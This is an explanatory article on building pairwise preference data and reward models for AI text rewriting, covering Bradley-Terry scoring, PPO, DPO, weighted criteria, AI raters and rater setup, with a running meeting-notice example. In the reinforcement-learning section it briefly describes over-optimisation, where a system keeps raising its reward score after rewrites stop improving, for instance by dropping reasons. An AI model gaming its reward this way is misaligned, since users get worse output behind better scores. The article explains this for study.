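# Pairwise preference data for text-rewriting reward models, and the handling of undecided and disagreeing raters

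## From a choice between two rewrites to a reward model

Text rewriting means revising an existing text, the source text, to follow an instruction while keeping whatever the instruction does not ask to change. The new version is called the rewrite. *Dr Genré* (Li, Nham and colleagues, 2025) describes text rewriting as a common use of large language models, which are programs that produce text by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing from those probabilities.

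A language model can learn to rewrite from examples, but examples alone do not show which of two acceptable rewrites people prefer. Developers therefore show people pairs of rewrites and record their choices. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each rewrite. Developers then train the language model to produce rewrites that score highly.

The instruction determines what a rewrite may change. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024) told their human writers to make a text more formal by replacing slang and contractions, avoiding references to the author or reader, and keeping to strictly standard grammar. To shorten a text, the writers were to trim words but match the tone and format of the source. Simplifying makes a text easier to understand, and proofreading corrects only spelling and grammar. Correcting a fact can require further changes later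 in the text. In an example from Li and colleagues, correcting a birth date means that an age difference stated later must also be corrected.

These kinds of rewriting differ considerably in how much of the source they change. A common measure is the edit ratio, the number of word-level edits divided by the length of the source text. In the training data of Li and colleagues, it averages 0.281 for fact correction and 0.729 for style changes. All these kinds of rewriting share a double demand, which *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) includes in its definition of the task: the new version of an argument has to be more appropriate and preserve as much of the content as possible.

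The running example has the source text "The meeting is moved to Thursday because Ana's flight was cancelled" and the instruction "make it more formal". Rewrite A is "Please be advised that the meeting will now take place on Thursday." It is clearly formal but leaves out the reason for the change. Rewrite B is "The meeting has been moved to Thursday, as Ana's flight was cancelled." It keeps all the information but is only slightly more formal than the source. Neither rewrite is a mistake that everyone would reject. Criteria for a good rewrite often conflict, as formality and completeness do here.

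### From examples to a recorded choice

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a general language model on examples that each contain an instruction, a source text and a good rewrite. This makes the model more likely to produce the good rewrite. Shu and colleagues used 24,384 examples. They drew 18,196 of them from Wikipedia's revision history, basing the instructions on the editors' summaries of their changes, and generated the rest with language models. The fine-tuned model can already produce both A and B, but its training included no comparison between them.

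The next step is to sample two rewrites from the model by running it twice on the same prompt, which is the instruction together with the source text. The rewrites differ because the model draws its words at random. A person, called the rater, then chooses the better one. The prompt, the preferred rewrite and the rejected one are recorded together as a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, mentions that some projects also let raters name no winner.

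*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that the first work of this type on language models had people choose among four outputs, and that later work on summarisation switched to pairs.

A preference pair holds very little information. If a rater picks rewrite A, which omits the reason for the move, the record does not show whether she thought the reason unimportant or failed to notice it was missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point with two answers to a medical question, where choosing the more cautious answer does not reveal how much the rater valued caution or brevity. A reward model has to infer these values from many pairs.

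The two rewriting systems described above did not use human choices for this step. Li and colleagues, citing a shortage of human preferences, sampled ten rewrites per prompt, had a language model score them, and kept the highest and lowest as a pair. A language model used this way is called an AI rater. Shu and colleagues used fixed rules to sort outputs into good and bad, and discarded any prompt whose outputs all fell on the same side. Such rules take little work to apply and are perfectly consistent, but they can consistently conflict with what people do. For example, one of the rules fails a shortened text if it keeps more than 60% of the source's length, but the shortenings that people wrote for the same group's test set keep about 80% on average, so a human shortening of average length would fail.

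### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the common design, in which the network reads the prompt x and the output y, and a linear layer turns its internal representation at the final position into a single number, r(x, y). The reward gap between A and B is r(x, A) − r(x, B).

To learn from choices, the model needs a rule that connects gaps to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It takes the probability that a rater prefers A to be the logistic function of the reward gap:

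P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the rater chose A. If the reward model gives A and B the same score, the gap is 0, the predicted probability of her choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If A scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313.

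| Score of preferred minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The loss never reaches zero, so a single recorded choice always pushes the gap wider, though more and more weakly. Other data limits the gap. If 100 raters compare A and B and 73 choose A, the 27 choices of B narrow the gap, and the value that best fits all 100 choices is almost exactly 1.

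Reward models seldom have that kind of help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each output typically appears in only one comparison. The scores can be sensible only because the network generalises from similar texts. The opposing records that limit the gap between the scores of A and B therefore mostly concern other meetings and other emails.

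Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about raters under which the formula holds. In their derivation, every output has a fixed true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each output's utility and picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, the share who choose A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. (A normal distribution gives the similar Thurstone model.) The Bradley-Terry model therefore treats disagreement only as variation around one shared scale. If half the staff of an office insist on formality and half insist on keeping the reason, the gap is 0, the same as for two rewrites that nobody can tell apart.

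The formula has another consequence, which matters whenever someone reads a raw score. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the predicted probability is 0.731. If A scores 13 and B scores 12, it is still 0.731. Zhao gives the general proof in one line. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt. Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and every predicted choice stays the same. The data therefore fix only the gaps between outputs for the same prompt, and the score has no absolute zero. A high score does not mean that a rewrite is good, since both rewrites in a pair may be poor. Nor does the training data support comparing the score of a formal meeting notice with that of a shortened complaint. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons across prompts as well, which would tie the separate scales together, but ordinary preference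 data does not contain them.

### Pairwise accuracy

Since raw scores mean little, developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training. They measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the preferred output the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), for instance, reports that a change in training raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83% on RewardBench, a general benchmark with no special focus on rewriting.

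Pairwise accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between two scores. A model that scores A higher than B by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that scores A higher by 5, although a gap of 5 implies near-certainty. Zhao therefore also asks for checks of calibration and of how the finished system behaves. In a calibrated model, outputs with a predicted 0.73 probability of winning win about 73% of the time.

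Disagreement among raters also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. If 73 in 100 raters prefer A and the test set records the choice of one rater drawn at random, a model that correctly predicts the majority's preference will still be marked wrong on this pair 27 times in 100. An accuracy of 75% could therefore come from a weak model tested on clear pairs or an excellent one tested on contested pairs.

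### Reinforcement learning against the score

With the reward model fixed, the rewriting system goes through a last stage of training. It writes a rewrite, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring rewrites more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial, still presents reward fitting followed by reinforcement learning as the usual way to learn from preferences. The system maximises

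average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π stands for the probabilities of the system in training, π₀ for those of the fine-tuned model it started from, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first have moved from the second. The constant β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names over-optimisation as a standing risk of the method: the system can go on raising its score after the rewrites have stopped improving. If most raters chose rewrites like A, a system under no restraint could learn that dropping reasons pays.

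This objective has an exact solution in theory, where one can list every possible rewrite. The best system multiplies each rewrite's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). Suppose the fine-tuned model was equally likely to write either, and the gap is 1. With β = 1, the trained system writes A 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often, even though 27 in 100 raters preferred B.

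Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. That holds when a system samples several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score. Under the penalised objective, the size of the gap between scores also matters, and it depends on how the loss uses the labels.

The gains for rewriting so far are modest. Shu and colleagues had five language experts rate outputs for 80 test examples on a scale from 0 to 2. Reinforcement learning raised the average score for preserving content from 1.777 to 1.835. The average for following the instruction rose from 1.641 to 1.648, a difference too small to support a conclusion with 80 examples. Rewrites by human experts scored 1.949 for preserving content and 1.833 for following the instruction. The reward model had learned its rewriting preferences from the rule-made pairs, so these results do not show what human choices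 would have added.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many later experiments skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It works by reading the exact solution above backwards. If the best system for a given reward is known, one can solve for the reward:

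r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y) is short for the probability of y given the prompt, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is a sum over all possible rewrites and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps between outputs for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

gap = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

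DPO puts this gap into the same loss as before, −log σ(gap), and adjusts the language model to reduce the loss. Suppose the fine-tuned model gave A a log-probability of −20 and B one of −18, and after some training the values are −16 and −24. A has gained 4 and B has lost 6, a difference of 10. With β = 0.1, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313, the same as in the table. The gap would also be 1 if A had fallen to −22 and B to −30, though both would then be less probable than before. A low DPO loss therefore shows only that the preferred rewrite has become more probable relative to the rejected one.

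Because DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's, a change in how a label counts when fitting a reward model can also be made in DPO. One can also measure the pairwise accuracy of DPO's implicit score, β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), on held-out pairs. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new rewrites and scoring them.

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they did not test rewriting. Li and colleagues chose PPO for rewriting. They wanted separate scores for following the instruction, coherence and avoiding needless edits, so that they could weight these differently for each kind of rewriting. They also wanted the system to explore beyond what the fine-tuned model already wrote.

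## What makes one rewrite better than another

Each score that Li and colleagues wanted corresponds to a separate question about a rewrite. Developers of rewriting systems have disagreed about which questions to ask, who should answer them and how to turn the answers into a reward.

### The criteria

Shu and colleagues gave their raters exact definitions for most criteria. For instruction following, a rewrite earns 2 points if it complies fully or with minor deviations, 1 if it departs significantly from the instruction, and 0 if it largely ignores it. Li and colleagues call this criterion "agreement" and break the instruction into small requirements, so a list of six factual errors becomes six corrections to check.

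A rewrite can change the meaning of a text by losing information or adding it. Shu and colleagues score losses as content preservation and additions as factuality. The content preservation scale is lenient. A rewrite that lacks one or two elements of the meaning can still earn 2 points, and it drops to 1 only when about half the content is missing. The source text about the meeting has just two elements, the new day and the reason for it. Rewrite A omits the reason, which is one element but also half the content, so it fits both scores.

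Raters judge coherence by whether the rewrite makes sense on its own, without checking it against the source, so a notice that mistakenly moved the meeting to Friday would still count as coherent. Li and colleagues use coherence mainly to mean that no part of the rewrite contradicts another. Shu and colleagues also include ease of reading, and they score grammar and spelling separately as fluency.

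Li and colleagues call a rewrite concise if it avoids needless edits, regardless of its length. They measure this by the edit ratio, the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the source, where lower is better. Rewrite B changes "is" to "has been" and "because" to "as", which takes three edits on an 11-word source, a ratio of 0.27. Rewrite A takes at least 12 edits, replacing all 11 words and adding one, a ratio of 1.09.

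Shu and colleagues, by contrast, prefer a higher edit ratio, within reason, because a low one suggests that the system has barely rewritten anything. They asked the people who wrote their test set to change as many words as possible. The preferences differ because the tasks do. Someone who wants one date corrected hopes to get the rest of the text back unchanged, while someone who asks for a paraphrase does not. In both cases, the ratio counts necessary and unnecessary edits alike.

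Whether a rewrite should change the style depends on the instruction. "Make it more formal" calls for a change in style, but for "shorten", the guidelines require the rewrite to match the tone of the source. Even a single style can be hard to judge. For example, the guidelines for formal writing discourage addressing the reader, and A opens with "Please be advised", which arguably does so.

| Criterion | What the rater has to read | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
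|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | Instruction, source and rewrite | Clearly more formal | Slightly more formal |
| Losing no content | Source and rewrite | Omits the reason | Keeps everything |
| Adding no content | Source and rewrite | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Coherence | Rewrite only | Coherent | Coherent |
| Avoiding needless edits | Instruction, source and rewrite | Edit ratio 1.09 | Edit ratio 0.27 |

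### How one choice hides the criterion behind it

Rewrite A is more formal, but it omits a reason that B includes. A rater who must pick one winner has to weigh the formality against the missing reason, and the instruction doesn't specify how.

If she picks A, her choice could equally well reflect a liking for set phrases such as "Please be advised" or a liking for notices that give no reasons. A reward model that learned either preference would predict her choice correctly, but the two models would score rewrites of the next text differently. If the source announces that the office is closed on Monday because of a gas leak, the model that favours set phrases will score "Please note that the office will be closed on Monday owing to a gas leak" higher, while the model that favours missing reasons will score "The office will be closed on Monday" higher.

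Such conflicts also appear in measurements. For fact correction, Li and colleagues tested a method that pastes each correction into place and leaves every other word alone. Of all the methods they compared, it had the highest agreement (0.924), so it would have ranked first if scored only on following the instruction. It also had the lowest coherence (0.412), because the surrounding sentences were still based on the old facts.

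### Dr Genré

Li and colleagues responded by giving each criterion its own reward. Their method, Dr Genré, trains a single model to correct facts, change style, and revise emails in response to conversational requests ("this email is a bit dry").

They first fine-tune a smaller model, PaLM 2-S, on rewrites produced by a larger one, PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then serves as the AI rater, scoring the ten rewrites sampled for each prompt on agreement and coherence. They use a different agreement prompt for each kind of rewriting but a single coherence prompt, because coherence depends only on the finished text.

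From the pairs of best and worst rewrites, Li and colleagues train two reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, one for agreement and one for coherence. Conciseness needs no reward model, since a program can compute the edit ratio. PPO then maximises a weighted sum, under the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model:

reward = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × conciseness

They set the weights by hand for each kind of rewriting, and for comparison they also trained a version with the same weights everywhere.

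| Kind of rewriting | Agreement | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact correction | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Style | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Conversational emails | 0.563 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Comparison version, all kinds | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.313 |

The weights can decide which rewrite gets the higher reward. Suppose the agreement model gives A 0.9 and B 0.6, both are equally coherent, and conciseness is the negative of the edit ratio. A then leads by 0.3 on agreement and trails by 0.82 on conciseness. With the style weights, A gains 0.10 and loses 0.18, so B gets the higher reward. With the email weights, A gains 0.17 and loses 0.10, so A gets the higher reward. The missing reason affects the total only through the few words deleted, because none of the three rewards directly measures lost content.

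Against the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, the results were mixed.

| Kind of rewriting | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Dr Genré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact correction | Agreement | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| | Coherence | 0.540 | 0.640 |
| | Edit ratio | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Style | Agreement | 0.916 | 0.964 |
| | Coherence | 0.684 | 0.683 |
| | Edit ratio | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Conversational emails | Agreement | 0.931 | 0.965 |
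| | Coherence | 0.847 | 0.867 |
| | Edit ratio | 0.104 | 0.124 |

On fact correction, reinforcement learning improved coherence considerably, but agreement fell slightly. The coherence gain roughly reversed a drop caused by fine-tuning, since the original PaLM 2-S, prompted with a few examples, had already scored 0.637 before fine-tuning. On style, the system followed instructions better but edited more, which the group's own definition of conciseness treats as worse. On emails, both agreement and coherence improved, again with more editing.

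Separate weights gave less control in practice than the formula suggests. On fact correction, the comparison version put 2.5 times as much weight on conciseness as Dr Genré did, yet its edit ratio was higher, 0.058 against 0.027. It put a third of the weight on coherence and still scored slightly better, 0.652 against 0.640. One model learns all the tasks, so the weights for one task can affect results on the others, and with 250 test queries the small difference in coherence may be due to chance.

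AI raters supplied both the training labels and most of the test scores. PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, and another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Ultra, scored the finished system for agreement and coherence. Li and colleagues report no human comparison of the final rewrites and concede that AI raters may miss nuances of what people prefer, especially in conversational rewriting.

The side-by-side test on emails is a reason to treat an AI rater's preferences with caution. When the fine-tuned model's email came first, the rater's average confidence was 0.435 in Dr Genré's email and 0.097 in the fine-tuned model's. When Dr Genré's came first, the figures were 0.258 and 0.206. Dr Genré was ahead in both orders, but its lead shrank from 0.338 to 0.052.

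### Rewards from rules and classifiers

Earlier rewriting systems didn't use preference judgments from people or AI raters. Many of their checks relied on natural language inference (NLI), in which a model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. These checks test for additions by asking whether the rewrite follows from the source, and for losses by asking whether the source follows from the rewrite. Rewrite B should pass both tests. Rewrite A should pass the first but fail the second, because readers can't infer from it that the flight was cancelled.

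Under the fixed rules of Shu and colleagues, a rewrite received 1 if it had an NLI probability of at least 0.7 in both directions, met a minimum edit ratio and stayed within limits on length, and 0 otherwise. A's formality could never make up for its missing reason. Thresholds also have to fit the task. The published formula sets the minimum edit ratio at 1.2, although the human rewrites in the test set average 0.71. Taken literally, this rule would fail both A and B, but the figure may be a misprint, or the group may have computed the ratio differently in the formula.

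Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting*, used similar checks to train a model small enough to run on a phone. They skipped the pairs and the reward model and gave the checks to PPO directly:

reward = w₁ × NLI + w₂ × reversed NLI + w₃ × length ratio + w₄ × edit ratio + w₅ × repetition penalty

A language model first sorts each instruction into a type, such as shortening or elaborating, and the type determines the weights. For shortening, the length ratio has a negative weight and NLI a larger positive one. The repetition penalty deducts a fixed amount when an output repeats a sequence of words too often, because a model can get stuck in a loop. Since the components are added together, the gain from a shorter output can offset the loss from an omitted fact. Plain NLI detects only additions, so the weight for reversed NLI determines how strongly omissions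 are penalized.

Li and colleagues compared two systems on style rewriting, and each did better on the measures that its own reward contained. One was Dr Genré, and the other was an earlier system trained with a single reward based on rules like those Shu and colleagues used. The rule-trained system preserved meaning better according to NLI (0.926 against 0.894, and 0.883 against 0.868 with NLI applied in reverse). Dr Genré followed instructions better (0.964 against 0.904) and edited less. The rule-trained system also wrote much longer texts, averaging 181 words against 101.

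*LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* drew on human labels, but on labels of single texts. Annotators had marked 2,191 arguments from online reviews and discussions for appropriateness, three times each, and a classifier learned from their labels. A second measure compared the meaning of a rewrite with that of its source. The reward was

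α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

and the team trained four versions with different values of α, from appropriateness alone to mostly similarity.

This experiment is especially informative because people then judged the same rewrites both by criterion and in pairs. Fifteen native English speakers judged the rewrites, with five judging each item. They scored the rewrites from 1 to 5 on each criterion and, in a separate task, chose the better of two rewrites based on overall quality and appropriateness. The comparison also included rewrites by people and by the model before reinforcement learning.

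| Source of the rewrites | Appropriateness | Meaning kept | Fluency | Average rank from paired choices (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| Mostly appropriateness | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 |
| People | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |
| Equal emphasis | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
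| Mostly similarity | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |

The system that raters ranked first preserved meaning the least. The equal-emphasis version had the highest automatic score, which combined appropriateness, similarity and fluency, but raters ranked it fourth of six. Combining the raters' own criterion scores did not reproduce their choices either. The model before reinforcement learning ranks second by the geometric mean of the three scores but fifth by the paired choices.

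The team concluded that readers give priority to appropriateness. That may be right, but the six sources rank in the same order on fluency as on appropriateness, so these averages cannot show which of the two decided the choices. The raters had also read background material on appropriateness, and the question itself mentioned it. Some raters noticed that a rewrite had reversed the author's position, for example by turning "not" into "is". They were judging as readers, and the author would presumably give such a change more weight.

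### One overall judgment from an AI rater

An AI rater can also choose between whole rewrites if its prompt explains what to look for. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025) applied this to texts for language learners in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*. They wrote edit policies that specify which changes count as improvements for a given group of learners. The policy for advanced learners rewards replacing difficult words and leaving the sentence structure alone. The policy for intermediate learners rewards replacing difficult words, splitting sentences and cutting details.

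One of their source sentences is about a musician who was also the original bassist of a Swedish metal band but quit before it released a studio album. The model trained for advanced learners keeps it as one sentence and changes "quit" to "left". The model trained for intermediate learners splits it in two and drops "also" and "studio". Which output is better depends on the intended reader.

For each source text, four language models write one candidate each. The AI rater, Qwen3-32B, reads them in random order and picks a preferred and a dispreferred one. For sentences, its prompt lists rewards and penalties for particular edits, such as a high reward for replacing a difficult word and a moderate one for replacing a word that is already simple. For whole documents, the prompt includes an example rewrite to compare against, because users would struggle to specify the right mixture of edits.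 Wu and colleagues then train the simplification model on the pairs without a reward model, as in DPO. They used 7,000 pairs for each sentence policy.

A comparison in the same work supports making the policy explicit. Wu and colleagues also built pairs with a general quality measure trained on human annotations. Compared with models trained on the prompted AI raters' pairs, models trained on these pairs scored higher on LENS, a measure of overall simplicity (72.4 to 73.5, against 70.2 to 71.4), but lower on a test of word-level simplification (41.5 to 42.2, against 43.3 to 43.9). The general measure is closely related to LENS, which partly explains the higher LENS scores. With prompted AI raters, switching to another policy requires only a new prompt and new pairs. All these scores are automatic, however, and Wu and colleagues leave a thorough human evaluation to future work.

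*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adapts chapters of novels to individual tastes, using the reader's satisfaction as the main reward. In a pilot study with 10 participants and 8 books, changing only the style raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51. Adding scene descriptions, emotions and other detail consistent with the plot raised it to 4.27, but slightly reduced fidelity and coherence. Much of this added detail would count as a fault under the usual definition of factuality.

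To obtain pairs, Cui and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn the reviews of 780 readers into taste profiles, write five versions of each chapter, and rank the versions by their fit to a profile. Their reward model learns from pairs of ranked versions with a loss that is algebraically the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. It reads the profile and the rewrite but never the source, so it has no direct way to detect a lost plot point. The final reward is

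reward = satisfaction + 0.15 × length term

where the length term penalises rewrites shorter than 0.7 or longer than 1.3 times the source. Applied to the meeting notice, that range would run from 8 to 14 words, and both A and B, at 12 words each, would escape the penalty.

On the group's automatic measures, the system stayed close to the original story. Reinforcement learning raised the score for preserving the passage from 94.0 to 94.6 and the score for coherence from 91.1 to 93.1, while a separate evaluator's score for fit to the reader rose from 7.59 to 7.78. The underlying language model had already scored 94.1 for preserving the passage before any of the group's training. Language models supplied the preservation and coherence scores, so these figures carry the same uncertainty as those for Dr Genré.

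In Cui and colleagues' checks with people, annotators agreed with the AI rankings 81% of the time on a sample of pairs, and the reward model's judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of three human raters on 40 further story pairs. These small samples give some support for replacing human pairs with AI-rated ones in this task. However, the reward model's pairwise accuracy fell from 95.9% on pairs that the AI rater had ranked far apart to 76.9% on pairs it had ranked close together. Dr Genré pairs the best of ten rewrites with the worst, so its reward models learned mostly from clear cases. It is less clear whether they can order two good rewrites correctly, which matters more as a system improves.

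### Separate scores or one overall judgment

The main argument for separate scores is that a developer can see what went wrong and change the balance without collecting new judgments. If an office complains that its notices no longer give reasons, the developer can raise the weight on content, which isn't possible with a record of overall choices. Narrow questions are also easier to define, and the raters of Shu and colleagues agreed well on each of them. With AI raters, asking several questions about every rewrite costs little.

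Someone has to choose the weights for a weighted sum, however. Li and colleagues set theirs by experiment, and the argument-rewriting results show that a plausible formula can be far from what people choose. A weighted sum also assumes that criteria trade off at a constant rate. A reader may accept the loss of a minor detail for better style but reject any rewrite that gets the day wrong, however elegant. The pass-or-fail rules of Shu and colleagues can rule out such rewrites, but they treat every rewrite that passes as equally good. Qualities missing from the list of criteria also earn no reward. A list written for correcting facts would not have included the added detail that readers in the StoryLens pilot enjoyed.

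An overall judgment avoids these problems because the rater applies her own weights to each text and can respond to qualities that nobody listed. But her weights depend on how the developer words the question and on whether she judges as the writer or as a reader, and accidental features such as fluency also affect her choice. This may be acceptable for a product with one stable purpose. But if a system both corrects dates and enlivens emails, choices made for one task can mislead the reward model on the other, unless the model learns to take the instruction into account.

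The two kinds of record work best together. If raters give criterion scores and an overall choice for the same pairs, the developer can estimate the weights from the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁ × formality gap + w₂ × content gap)

Suppose A leads by one point on formality and trails by one point on content, and 73% of raters choose A. Then w₁ − w₂ is about 1. Many different weights satisfy that equation, so to find the weights the developer also needs pairs with different gaps, such as two equally formal notices, only one of which gives the reason. Pairs sampled at random from a model may contain few of these, so the developer has to look for them deliberately.

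## Collecting the comparison

Before any rating starts, a developer decides whether to look for particular pairs, who the raters will be, what they will see and which answers they can give. Each decision changes the labels, even when the rewrites stay the same.

### Which rewrites to pair

The simplest method is to sample two rewrites of the same source text at random. Many of these pairs are close in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. In Sun and colleagues' model, a rater picks the better of two outputs with probability σ(β × Δ), where Δ is the difference between their true utilities and β is the rater's ability. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right.

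This rule can be used to calculate the share of correct labels that random sampling produces. If output quality follows a normal distribution, that share depends only on the variance of β times the quality gap between two outputs.

| Variance of the scaled gap | Labels that name the better output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

(Sun and colleagues report these percentages for the variance of single outputs, but their formula gives them only for the variance of the gap, which is twice as large.) Doubling a rater's ability quadruples the variance, which raises the share from 67.5% to 77.8%. Doubling the spread of quality among the outputs has the same effect. A developer who wants cleaner labels can therefore find better raters or pair outputs that differ more in quality.

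In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), professional writers compared versions of fiction, non-fiction and marketing texts that a reward model had scored from 1 to 10. They preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points apart.

Li and colleagues paired the best of several rewrites with the worst, which widens the gap in quality within each pair. If the quality of ten rewrites follows a normal distribution, the best and worst are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two rewrites drawn at random. The wider gap makes the labels less noisy, provided that whoever picks the best and worst rewrites does so correctly.

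When one rewrite is much better than the other, however, nearly everyone prefers it, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small error in the predicted probability p becomes an error roughly 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. If the true gap is 0, an error of 0.01 in the probability shifts the estimated gap by about 0.04. If the true gap is 3, the same error shifts it by about 0.22. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve outputs that are fairly close in reward. Raters also make the most mistakes on close pairs, so a developer who relies on these pairs needs more labels. Avoiding them leaves the reward model with little training on fine distinctions.

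The cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues recommend could also make the labels more accurate. They prove that, for a broad class of quality distributions, outputs for different prompts differ more in quality on average than outputs for the same prompt, so raters label them correctly more often. The proof assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the size of the difference. That may not hold for rewriting, where a rater would have to read two source texts and decide which rewrite served its own instruction better. Sun and colleagues also trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, which combined six levels of annotation noise with three ways of sampling outputs, and they report that the results support a plain classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. The classifier predicts whether each output won or lost and doesn't need the two outputs to share a prompt.

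Developers can also pair outputs of different systems, or a system's output with a human text. These pairs vary widely, but each source leaves its own traces in the wording, and a reward model can learn to recognise the source instead of the quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a commercial AI-text detector on pairs containing a published author's text and an AI imitation, with the author's text counted as better. The detector got every pair right, although it doesn't assess quality. On pairs that didn't mix human and AI text, it did about as well as guessing.

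Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem by pairing only outputs of the same model. The model simplified sentences from German-language news, and 13 people with a background in computational linguistics chose the pairs. For each sentence, one of them read 20 simplifications and picked two that followed from the source, read well and used different strategies, such as splitting a sentence or deleting part of it. They also favoured pairs with equal information. Rewrites A and B of the meeting notice differ in information, since only B gives the reason.

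When both texts in a pair contain the same information, a rater's choice is easier to interpret because the rater can't be trading content for style. Training only on these pairs did not reliably help models learn the choices, though. When Gao and colleagues tried it, pairwise accuracy rose for three of their six models and fell for the other three. Training each model only on pairs it had generated itself also raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for three. Both restrictions also reduced the training data and changed the test pairs, so these results can't isolate the effect of pair selection.

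### What the rater sees

A rater who doesn't see the source text can judge whether a rewrite reads well, but not whether it is faithful. If she compared rewrites A and B and only B mentioned a cancelled flight, she couldn't tell whether A had left it out or B had made it up.

Gao and colleagues hid the source from most of their raters because many of them had reading difficulties, and a third text would have added to the effort. The raters also didn't need the source to judge which text was easier to understand, and the pair creators had already checked faithfulness. Four simplification experts judged the same pairs, two with the source and two without it. Showing the source had no visible effect on how consistently they judged repeated pairs, although four people are too few to rule one out.

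Developers can also show raters what changed, for instance by highlighting the edits or listing the reasons for them. This helps a rater find a small edit in a long text, but it may also persuade her that the edit was needed. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, dealt with this risk by asking questions in stages. They had a language model rewrite ambiguous sentences in summaries of short stories. Three raters first judged whether one version of a sentence was faithful to the story, then saw the other version and chose the better one. For rewrites they preferred, the raters also judged the model's stated reasons. By majority vote, they marked 69% of the reasons, on average, as important to their preference. They also rejected nonsensical reasons in five of six checks, so they weren't just accepting every reason they were shown.

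The order in which rewrites appear can also influence the choice. Subbiah and colleagues randomly decided which version appeared in the summary and which appeared as the alternative. Raters preferred the version in the summary 57.1% of the time (p = 0.08), and the group concluded that position did not bias them. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The percentage is consistent with 52 of 91 choices, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

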